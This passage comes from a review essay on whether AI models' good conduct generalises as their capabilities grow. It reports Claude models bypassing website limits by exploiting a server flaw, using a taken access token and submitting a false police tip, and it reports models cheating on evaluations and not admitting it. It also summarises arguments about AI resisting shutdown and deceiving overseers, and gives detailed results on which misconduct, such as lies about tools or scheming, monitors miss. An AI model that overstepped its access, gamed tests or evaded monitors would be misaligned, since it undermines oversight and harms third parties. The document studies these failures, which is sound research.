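That happened in the incidents that Anthropic investigated. Claude models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task. Here, belief in a simulation accompanied worse behaviour, so a model that recognises a test may also look more dangerous than it would be in use.

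Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. Anthropic later tested newer models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. These models took harmful actions substantially less often, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because the environment was in fact simulated, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. It says that how to design tests that represent a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem.

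### Testing the model or testing the system

Even a realistic test may examine something different from what customers receive. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write behaviour in use as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is everything built around it, including its instructions, memory and tools, and C is the setting, including the users, the kind of task and who supervises it. They imagine two hospitals that use the same model to advise on drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other first makes it ask about the patient's history, allergies and current medicines. A doctor who asks both systems the same question gets an immediate answer from one and a request for missing information from the other. No test of M alone could tell the hospitals apart.

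The formal point is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how much S and C matter. If behaviour hardly depended on them, testing the model alone would be good enough. Vishwarupe and colleagues offer some evidence that it isn't. They ran three leading models under four sets of instructions, and people rated 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions applied. Instructions to help users check the answers raised one model's rating for doing so to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. A developer therefore can't assume that instructions will affect one model the way they affected another.

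They also examined 16 published alignment benchmarks. None scored whether a model's answer helps the user check it, for example by stating assumptions or admitting uncertainty. If the wholesaler's assistant marks a guessed amount as a guess, the office manager can correct the reminder, but an unmarked guess may go out to the customer. A benchmark that scores only whether the amount is right would give both drafts the same score.

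The system around a model can also make it safer than its test results suggest. Claude's security tests ran without the filters Anthropic uses with its released models, and the company found that the filters for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage cheating effectively.

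### What cheating rates can predict

Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Gray Swan's cheating rates come from a public tracker, which Gray Swan and Nvidia have extended to 17 criteria. In tests of resistance to prompts that carry hostile instructions, attacks succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's own Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

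The differences in cheating between the best and worst models are far too large to be noise, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Grok 4.7 on both the Gray Swan and CheatBench tests. A customer choosing between those two models has good evidence about which is more likely to cheat. She can be much less certain how often either would cheat in her business, because the two tests gave different rates for each model and neither set of scenarios is a sample of her work.

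A model that never cheated in any of Gray Swan's 25 cheating scenarios could still cheat in up to 11 per cent of the situations that agents meet at work, even if the scenarios were a random sample of those situations. Repeating each scenario many times would measure the model's behaviour in those 25 more precisely, but it would not lower that figure.

In AISI's security tests, with 475 runs per model, cheating ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI found that the models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked afterwards, so asking them was not a reliable way to detect it. They described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

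Developers have started to use these outside tests before release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists Gray Swan's cheating test among its checks before deployment. Customers can then compare models on a test that the developer did not design. But developers also have a reason to train on similar scenarios, and training on near-copies of a test can improve the score much more than it improves the model's conduct elsewhere.

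### What happened on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what Claude did when its tools reached live websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The report covers tests and work inside the company, so it does not measure how often customers' agents take unintended actions.

In most cases, Claude met an obstacle and worked around it instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the site's software and used it to run its own commands on the server, which let it finish the calculation. Claude Mythos 5 used an access token taken from a local government's property map to get public data that normally carried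 a fee. These models were skilled enough to complete the task, but they either did not recognize that they had no right to do so or did not act on that recognition.

Other cases look more like ordinary mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to fill in a form without submitting it, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

The same model also sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, and it wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a certain street, though the page did not describe a suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.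 If the model had written the same text in chat, without a browser to submit it, the text would have been harmless, and a rater might reasonably have approved it as a realistic example.

Anthropic considers the cases it has found minimal in impact and much less serious than the earlier security incidents. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, it is also extending alignment training from coding to web search and computer use. This narrows one gap between training and use that the failures had exposed. When the company tried new tools for detecting and blocking such actions, they stopped every reported case, though it already knew about those cases.

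Claude submitted the tip on 18 July. The police treated it as spam and did not pass it on. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September.

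## Do capabilities generalise further than values?

Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the Philadelphia police's form without trouble but misjudged whether to send it. Some researchers expect this pattern, in which skills carry over to a new setting and values don't, to get much worse as systems become more capable. Others think values should carry over more easily than skills. The main arguments date from 2022 to 2025, and many of the relevant experiments came later.

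### Why mistakes in values might last longer

In a 2022 essay, Soares predicted that a developer would one day train a system whose abilities extend far beyond its training, to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. The system would not need practice at its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without having evolved to build rockets. He called this change the "sharp left turn" and expected the system's alignment to fail during it.

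He imagined a developer called OpenMind that trains a system in video games and simulated worlds. The system learns to pursue goals that its operators state in English, to let them remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions as well as it answers any others. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities grow rapidly. It still avoids wishful thinking, as it learned to in training, but it no longer accepts shutdown, because a system with almost any goal can achieve more of it by staying switched on.

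Yudkowsky explained the asymmetry in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster published by MIRI, the institute where he and Soares work. A false belief leads to failed predictions and plans, so almost any task gives a system evidence of its mistake. A wrong goal need not cause any failures that the system would recognise. If the wholesaler's assistant confuses invoice numbers with customer numbers, its searches will fail until it works out why. If it instead cares more about an empty list of unpaid invoices than about treating customers fairly, it can keep writing off disputed debts, and every write-off will succeed by its own standard.

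Soares compares general ability to a well that systems slide into from many directions, because they learn the same lessons about thinking accurately from very different tasks. He argues that nothing comparable pulls a system towards the goals its developers intended.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the company Goodfire AI, adds that a capable system repairs its own skills. For example, a model might pick up a false rule from its training data, that answers to problems with logarithms almost always start with a 2. If it uses such an answer in a program that models a bridge in a storm, the program works badly, and the model tracks down the error. Another model might learn to value seeming nice, mixed with a desire to make people dependent on it, because its raters rewarded some flattery. It may notice this desire, but whether it tries to get rid of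 it depends on what it already values, and it might equally decide to drop the niceness.

### The analogy with human evolution

The pessimists' main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning those that were better at spreading their genes. It gave people hunger and sexual desire, but not a desire to spread their genes. For most of human history this made little difference to behaviour. People now understand genetics well enough to pursue fitness deliberately, but many use contraception to have sex without having children.

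Yudkowsky stresses that people abandoned natural selection's objective long after they started farming, when a burst of new technology, including contraception, overturned many features of ancestral life at once. He expects that a sharp gain in an AI system's abilities will likewise break many of the assumptions behind its alignment at once, leaving its developers little chance to fix the problems one at a time.

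The CoinRun agent did something similar on a smaller scale when it kept its skill at getting through levels but ignored the moved coin, although its abilities did not grow between training and testing. One reason pessimists prefer the human case, given by the pessimist in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, is that evolution is the only known optimisation process to have produced a general intelligence. That makes the human case relevant, but it is still only one example.

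### What was peculiar to evolution?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that human abilities took off for a reason that does not apply to AI. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they have learned disappears when they die, and only changes in their genes reach the next generation. Culture gave humans a way round this. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain updates itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation that comes to

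2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Evolution makes roughly one update per generation, while a person's brain makes about a billion learning steps in that time. Even if only 1 part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives in its culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers do not discard billions of learning steps for every one they keep, so they cannot get a similar speedup by starting to retain what was previously lost.

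Pope also rejects the idea that people were "trained" in the ancestral environment and then "deployed" in the modern one. He argues that each brain learns afresh, so a modern person is the product of a new training run in a new environment. Differences between modern people and their ancestors therefore don't show how a trained system behaves when its environment changes. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a summary of his further replies, argues that natural selection could not discourage a taste for ice cream because the ancestral environment contained none, but a developer who sees a model acquire an unwanted taste can train against it.

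Because of this deliberate control, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* uses animal breeding as its preferred analogy for training. Christiano had earlier made a similar comparison. He thought that if careful, friendly people kept breeding humans for friendliness, the process might plausibly fail only once the humans' abilities were far beyond those of people today.

Pope listed eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in capability to support his view that alignment methods survive technical progress. He expected some interference between them but thought ordinary engineering could overcome it, and he suggested testing this by picking pairs at random. He was more worried about systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, but thought that risk was manageable too. Critics replied that his eleven advances, which included cheaper arithmetic and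 better-tuned training settings, were small, and that the danger came from large ones. One reader also pointed out that human abilities jumped again long after culture began, once enough people were working together.

Pope's argument is stronger on the speed of the human take-off than on human goals. The waste in evolution explains why abilities could grow so fast after culture appeared. It doesn't rule out that training for one result can produce a system that pursues another, which has happened in experiments that didn't involve evolution. Still, human evolution is a single case that nobody supervised, so it is weak evidence of how often supervised training will go wrong.

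Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* goes further and says that the pessimists have no testable theory. It criticises a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which compares the future preferences of AI systems to the human love of ice cream and the peacock's tail, both hard to predict. Soares had anticipated this complaint in 2022, when he said that good answers to moral questions would tell him little about how hard alignment is, and that most of the early warning he expected had already arrived. He admitted that this was inconvenient, because sceptics were likely to stay sceptical until it was too late.

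### Is judging easier than doing?

Millidge (2024) argues the reverse of the pessimists' slogan in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. People discuss their values constantly, so a language model learns about them with almost no extra training while it learns about the world. Developers often make a reward model by adding one small layer to a language model, and Millidge takes the success of this method as a sign that the language model had already done the difficult learning. AI agents at the time, by contrast, struggled to act coherently over long periods.

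He also argued that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. Young children know when things have gone wrong, even in new situations, long before they can put them right. Uncertainty is also easier to handle when judging. A system that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will usually do fine, but there is no equally simple rule for how to act when it isn't sure what will work.

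The comparison with proofs holds when the judge can see everything that matters, as a reader of a proof can, but an action may have effects that nobody sees for months. Even when everything is visible, checking work can be harder than producing it, as Engels and colleagues' estimates for faults planted in programs suggest. An assistant that assumed the worst about every unfamiliar payment would be of little use, and it would be safe only if it could tell which payments were unfamiliar.

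Millidge acknowledged some of these limits. He warned that a strong system optimising directly against a weaker reward model could find its flaws, and experiments on reward hacking have confirmed this. He also said he did not fully understand how developers could get values into the part of a system that acts by trained habit, rather than the part that plans.

Most of Millidge's evidence concerns what a model can judge, but Soares was predicting what a model will pursue, so both slogans could be true. The two sides most often misunderstand each other over this difference, as they did when discussing Barnett's argument about GPT-4.

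### What a bias towards simplicity favours

Training tends to find simple solutions that fit the data, and this simplicity bias is one reason neural networks work on new cases. If human values are fairly simple, as Millidge believes, the bias should help a model learn them.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that a preference for simple programs helps competence much more than alignment. The world is regular enough that the simplest program fitting a large amount of data will contain a good description of the world. But the simplest program fitting a developer's alignment data may not have the goals the developer intended, because the data contain mistakes. For example, a model that sincerely cared about people would score lower with raters than one that flattered them, because it would sometimes tell them things they didn't want to hear.

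A preference for simple rules can break a tie between two rules that fit the feedback equally well, but it can't do much against feedback that consistently supports the wrong one. A simplified calculation illustrates this, although real training doesn't compute these odds. Suppose that a rule of plain honesty is 20 bits shorter than a rule of honesty with an exception for flattering raters, and that each extra bit halves a rule's initial odds. Plain honesty then starts with odds of about a million to one in its favour. But suppose some raters reward flattery, and each of their judgements shifts the odds towards the exception by a tenth of a bit. After 200 such judgements the odds are even, and after 400 they are about a million to one in favour of the exception.

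A developer's mistakes do less harm to a model's skills than to its values. In one of the essay's examples, a team means to train a model on weather data but uses Spanish Wikipedia by accident. The model learns less about the weather than they hoped, but it may still end up smarter than it was. Accidentally rewarding flattery has no similar benefit.

The essay assumes that good values are a narrow target. The 2026 training studies partly counter this, since good conduct taught in one field often appeared in others. Training may also exert a general pull towards good values, but if so the pull is weak, because scores on OpenAI's different safety tests were only weakly correlated.

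### How much will future systems learn by themselves?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the dispute in 2025 and traced part of it to different pictures of future AI. He describes open-ended progress as a loop in which people or machines generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data. Byrnes thought the language models of the time barely did this by themselves. They could generate ideas and often judge them, but they could not permanently revise what they knew outside training.

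In his account, many optimists are thinking of systems like these, with people involved at almost every step, while pessimists are thinking of systems that run the whole loop alone, in any field, for as long as they operate. Such a system causes its own distribution shift, because every discovery can give it options and concepts that its feedback never covered, and the next discovery builds on those.

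Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training and offers a story instead. An intelligent designer called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and some innate drives, such as a liking for sweet food. She tests them in the Africa of that time, where they behave much as she hoped. When she returns in 2025, she finds soft drinks, video games, hormonal contraception and people taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. The drives haven't changed, but people have used what they learned to build a world she never tested them in.

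Some writers object that humans are hardly a failure by evolution's standard, since there are now billions of us. Byrnes replies that Ev is fictional, so readers can decide for themselves whether she is pleased with the outcome. He argues that the outcome surprises her, and that a developer might be surprised in the same way.

Unlike Ev, developers can watch their systems, examine their internal activity and correct them as they go. Byrnes considers this an important difference, but he doubts that people could supervise a system closely once it understood things they did not. He accepts the optimists' point that values can extend beyond skills. For example, he does not know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. An AI system could likewise oppose something it did not know how to do, if it really held the relevant value and kept it as its ideas changed. Byrnes leans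 towards pessimism about this but does not think failure is certain.

He also argues that nobody can settle the matter by observing current models, because they have not yet started to learn in this way. That is probably true of the final outcome, but the two sides also disagree about the steps leading to it, and researchers can already test some of those.

### Does more knowledge bring better conduct?

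If a model's values draw on the same knowledge as its skills, the two should improve together. An assistant that learns more about contracts would also get better at recognising unfair demands for payment. If its values are a separate set of habits, it could become an expert on contracts while keeping the habits it learned from ratings of single drafts.

Language models clearly do represent human values, but Soares expected as much. Work on models' internal activity is more useful because it can connect a representation to behaviour. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, models have internal representations of traits such as flattery and malice, which researchers can turn up or down. Doing so changes a model's behaviour, but it doesn't capture everything the model associates with a word like "evil". Li and colleagues' cheese experiment also favours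 the optimists, since what the models had read about their preferences shaped how they generalised.

In other results, models failed to act on what they knew. Beigi and colleagues' coding model, for example, submitted answers that it acknowledged were wrong. There is therefore strong evidence that models have the relevant knowledge and moderate evidence that this knowledge can shape their behaviour, but hardly any evidence on whether it would still do so after a large gain in ability.

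An experiment could look for this directly. Researchers would take a well-behaved model and find the internal representations its good behaviour depends on. They would then train it to a high level in a field it knew little about, without feedback on its conduct, and test it on cases in that field where the right action differs from the one a rater would prefer. If its conduct improved as it came to understand the field, and the same representations were responsible, Millidge's view would have much stronger support than it has now. If its skill rose while its conduct stayed poor or got worse, the result would favour Soares. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with larger models, since Soares expects the trouble only once abilities generalise very far.

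### Does correction keep up with ability?

Pope's reply to the evolution analogy depends on people continuing to oversee the system. Suppose a system that learns as it works starts with 100 small flaws in its skills and 100 in its values. Each week, it discovers and corrects a tenth of the remaining flaws in its skills through ordinary work, while people find and correct a hundredth of the remaining flaws in its values. After 20 weeks, about 12 flaws remain in its skills and 82 in its values. If people also corrected a tenth each week, the two numbers would be equal. The asymmetry that pessimists describe therefore depends partly on how well oversight works, which developers have some control over.

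At present, people can still correct models. Hubinger (2025) wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that reviewers could understand what models were doing by looking at their work directly, and sometimes needed another model's help only because the transcripts were long. His view carries some weight because he works on alignment at Anthropic and expects it to be hard, but he was judging the models of 2025. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has sped up since then, and the delay in noticing the false tip to the police shows that correction can come late.

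A limitation of current models also makes the asymmetry smaller than the pessimists' argument suggests. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that a model loses what it learns during a conversation when the conversation ends. A model that discovers its mistake about logarithms will make it again in a later conversation, unless it has kept a note or its developer has retrained it. Retraining also gives the developer a chance to correct the model's values. A model that permanently updated itself as it worked could improve its skills between those chances. It would also be harder to check, because, as *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) warns, many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that doesn't change.

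Strong evidence shows that feedback continues today, and moderate evidence suggests that it is getting harder to supply in time. This evidence is much less informative about systems whose work no person can follow. In his MIRI list, Yudkowsky predicts that some problems will appear only in such systems, including models that behave well to deceive their overseers.

Researchers could help settle this by planting faults in the work of each new generation of models, always on the hardest tasks that generation can manage, and recording how many the overseers find and how quickly. Some of the faults should be errors of conduct, such as an otherwise sound program that quietly copies customer data somewhere it shouldn't. Pope's confidence would look justified if overseers with the best available tools found as many faults after several generations as at the start, while a steady fall would support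 Yudkowsky. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a fall would be more informative than a steady rate.

### Does ability jump or climb?

Predictions of a sharp left turn vary in strength. *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022) separates the core claims from optional ones. The core claims are that capabilities generalise to many fields, that alignment methods that worked earlier then fail, and that people cannot intervene successfully. The optional claims are that the capabilities all arrive together and that they arrive suddenly. The change could be sudden if a system has been improving gradually at many skills but can't make full use of them until it acquires one more.

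Progress so far looks gradual. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the computing power needed for pretraining rises with the 20th power of the accuracy wanted, so doubling accuracy would take about a million times as much computing power. Better algorithms can speed up progress, and so can AI systems that do AI research, a route to rapid progress that Pope took seriously. He expected it to be less abrupt than the human take-off and to leave time for experiments. METR's estimate fits that expectation, because progress at double the rate is still gradual.

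This is fairly strong evidence about the past but weaker evidence about the future. Behaviour can change abruptly even when capability grows smoothly, as it did for several of Pan and colleagues' agents once they passed a threshold. *Sharp Left Turn*, a 2020s review of Soares's essay, adds that he was describing a particular mechanism, not extrapolating a trend. If current systems lack that mechanism, we can learn little about it from their smooth record.

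Such a mechanism is most likely to appear in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues wrote in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) that the field still largely treated continual learning as a matter of managing context, the text a model has in front of it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that this approach will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, as models get better at writing notes for themselves and ignoring irrelevant ones, which would be another rise in capabilities. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) doubts that notes are enough for what he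 considers real continual learning, so success with notes would not reassure him.

A slow transition is safer only if people use the time. Byrnes expects the transition to be more gradual than a single training run and thinks it might take a couple of years, but he fears that people will waste them.

Once a system can keep learning by updating its own weights, researchers could let it work for several months in a closed environment and save a copy every week. They could give each copy the same tests of conduct, plus new ones that its latest skills made possible. If conduct held steady while skills grew across many fields, that would be real evidence against a sharp left turn. Soares predicted that conduct would suddenly get worse as those skills came together. He has said he might change his mind if systems passed certain levels of ability without such a turn, but he did not name the levels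 and hoped to recognise them when he saw them. Both sides would learn more from the experiment if they agreed on those levels before it began.

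## Why do these problems remain when the alignment method changes?

A developer who fears that a model's conduct will lag behind its skills could teach it values differently or add a way to catch its mistakes. Some methods work much better than others, but each gives her evidence only from the situations where she can apply it, and she then relies on that evidence elsewhere. If two models would behave the same in every case a method examines but differently when working in a customer's mailbox, she can't use that method to determine which one she has.

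No existing method can distinguish every pair of models that behave identically in tests, so some assumption about how a model will behave in new situations always goes untested. Methods differ in which pairs they can distinguish. For example, reading internal activity may distinguish two models that behavioural tests cannot.

### What each method improves and what it leaves open

| Method | What it improves | What must still hold in new situations |
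|---|---|---|
| Learning from ratings | Captures judgements that people can make but could not write down | What raters rewarded is also right in cases they never saw |
| Inferring goals from behaviour | Picks up wants that nobody has stated | The inferred goal, and the model of human error behind it, still fit when the options change |
| Written specifications | Give principles and reasons that cover more ground than examples | The model interprets the principles as intended and acts on them |
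| AI-assisted oversight | Allows more checking, and of harder work | The overseer's judgement stays sound where people cannot check it |
| Asking for help | Passes hard cases to someone who knows the answer | The system recognises which cases are hard |
| Reading internal activity | Can reveal what behaviour conceals | Internal patterns keep their meaning as the model changes |

The alignment methods that developers use most are similar. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) compares the standard forms of three: learning from human ratings, constitutional AI (in which an AI model does the rating) and direct preference optimisation (which needs no separate reward model). All three usually start from two text answers to one short prompt, but they differ in how the answers are rated. Switching methods may therefore correct bad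 ratings, but it does not widen the range of situations covered in training.

Inferring goals from behaviour uses different evidence, but the same choices can also be consistent with many goals. Explaining why conduct is good helps models apply it more widely, but so far researchers have shown this mostly for conduct that is right in every setting.

AI-assisted oversight addresses the fear that overseers will fall behind. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking it to report whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm and how urgently a person should look at it. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the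 high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. The assessments improve as the models do, because the model that had the conversation also assesses it.

This is good evidence that oversight can keep pace on one task, spotting users with harmful aims, but it gives a developer much less information about Claude's own values. A model whose values permit sending a final demand to a customer who disputes the bill may also fail to flag that action when it reviews the conversation. The 78 per cent figure also measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out any misuse that both missed.

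### Does good conduct survive new tools?

Developers who train a language model mainly on chat assume that its good behavior will carry over to a scaffold, the software around the model that feeds it information, turns its text into actions and stores its notes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young examine this assumption closely.

Results from ethics prompts may not carry over to agents, for several reasons. A prompt written to test a model's ethics usually makes the moral question obvious. An agent working in an office might receive a thread about lunch, a fire safety policy and an email mentioning tomorrow's software update, and it has to notice for itself that one of them matters. It also makes long plans from small steps that may each look harmless, and it reacts to the results as it goes. The scaffold also changes how the model reasons, by prompting it to plan and giving it a memory.

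Some experiments support these doubts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, even when nobody tried to trick them. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard training on ratings to a misaligned model, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary, and they wrote before Kutasov and colleagues showed that ethical advice given in chat could sharply reduce misconduct with tools. Conduct in chat therefore sometimes carries over to scaffolds, but developers can't yet predict when. Training the model inside a scaffold helps, but it is expensive, and customers use models in scaffolds the developer has never seen.

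### An agent that could ask for help

A system that does not know what to do in a new situation could stop and ask. This would work alongside any method of teaching values, and the system would not need to have the right values for every case in advance.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent could benefit from asking a mentor for help in CoinRun, the game in which an agent had learned to run right and ignore the coin. They trained one agent on levels with the coin always at the far right, and a second agent, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. They then put the first agent in 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved. Whenever it asked for help, the mentor chose its next action.

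The researchers first tried five rules that had the agent ask when it was unsure what to do. One triggered a request when the probability of the agent's most likely action fell below a threshold taken from its training runs. All five rules beat never asking, even when requests were rare, and none was significantly better than the others.

However, the agent often asked too late. The only change was that the coin was now in the middle of the level, but the agent rarely asked when it reached the coin. It asked most often at the far wall, after it had run past the coin and found nothing at the wall. Similarly, an assistant with access to a bank account would be no safer if it asked about a payment only after making it.

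Trinh and colleagues then used a detector that looked for unusual observations instead of actions the agent was unsure about. One version examined the raw screen image and the other examined the agent's internal representation of it. Both did better than the rules based on the agent's confidence, though the raw-image version only barely did. Neither clearly beat asking at random, which did significantly better than the confidence rules. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because many came early in the level, while the agent could still avoid its mistake.

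To see how much better the timing could be, they trained two controllers on levels with a moved coin to decide when the mentor should take over. A real developer could not do this without having the new situations in advance. Both controllers did far better than every other method. The controller that saw the screen called the mentor 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that saw only the agent's internal representation called the mentor less often when the coin was present (6.1 per cent) than when it was absent (13.4 per cent). It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

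Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation does not capture the coin at all. That may be slightly too strong, since Langosco and colleagues' agent missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, but it explains the bad timing well. In training, running right always led to the coin, so tracking the coin would have helped the agent little. When the coin moved, the agent stayed confident because it had never used the coin's position.

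The study also left out the cost of a mentor's time, which would count against asking at random in a real business.

### Monitors for unfamiliar failures

A language model keeps track of far more than a small game agent does, so it might be better at noticing when something is new. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava et al., 2026) tests this with monitors, which are separate models that read conversations and flag misconduct. Commercial monitors have already trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find one that is new to them, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, holding out seven kinds of misconduct for testing.

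They also added two detectors of unfamiliar text. One uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a conversation is to a model trained on safe ones. The other measures how far the monitor's internal activity, x, lies from its average on safe training conversations, μ:

distance = √((x − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (x − μ))

Σ describes how the activity varied across those conversations. A departure counts for more in a direction where the activity varied little. The researchers added the detectors' scores to the monitor's own, weighting the detectors as heavily as they could without reducing the number of familiar failures the monitor caught.

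Each monitor's threshold allowed it to flag 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations. For monitors built on a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, the shares of misconduct caught were:

| Misconduct | Monitor alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Answering after a jailbreak | 46.3% | 70.0% |
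| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8 and 45.7 per cent, but these include the familiar kinds of failure. Across the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the averages are about 31 and 39 per cent. The detectors clearly help with some failures but hardly help with lies about tools, which are among the failures that matter most for agents. A lie about a failed tool call may take up only a few words, so averaging perplexity over the whole conversation hides it.

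Harmless novelty gave the opposite result. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the monitor alone flagged none of them, but the monitor and distance detector together flagged 98.4 per cent. The same combination caught 2.7 per cent of the lies about tools. Both kinds of conversation were new, but the detector measured a very large distance for the change of language and almost none for the lies.

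Recognising an unfamiliar situation is therefore a generalisation problem too. Every conversation differs from the training data in many ways, such as its date, its wording and the customer's name. A useful detector has to pick out the differences that could change which action is right, and this requires much of the knowledge that value learning was supposed to provide.

Developers can improve detectors. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the distance detector's training data cut false alarms on Swahili from 98.4 to 7.6 per cent without changing the average share of misconduct caught. Someone first had to confirm that those conversations were harmless, which is harder for an agent's work than for a translation. Larger monitors also did better, and a small monitor with a detector did at least as well as a monitor 20 times its size without a detector.

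To see whether more varied training data would help, the researchers trained monitors on six of the seven unfamiliar kinds and tested them on the remaining one. They compared the results with what separate monitors, each trained on one extra kind, caught collectively. Combining the data produced a large gain for hidden tool use and scheming but made little difference for most of the others. Using five monitors together did not help, because their scores were highly correlated.

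Even a good detector creates a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose 100 of a million conversations contain unfamiliar misconduct. A monitor that catches 39 per cent of these would flag 39 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless conversations. Reviewers would read roughly 250 harmless conversations for every bad one, and more if many customers did something new but innocent.

### Looking inside the model

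Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour. They could detect a bad motive before the model acts on it, which no behavioural test can do.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts people could interpret. It now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

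Anthropic made the change partly because models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the easiest forms of oversight, so this trend makes other methods more urgent. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models misbehaved in incidents such as the break-ins during security tests.

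The most direct of the new tools turns internal activity into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One copy describes a pattern of activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

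Training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

These tools also depend on new situations resembling earlier ones. A describer learns from the model's activity in some range of settings. If the model later acquires a concept with no counterpart in that range, the description may use the nearest familiar words, and a reader might not notice the error. Even if the description is perfect, someone still has to judge whether the thought is bad.

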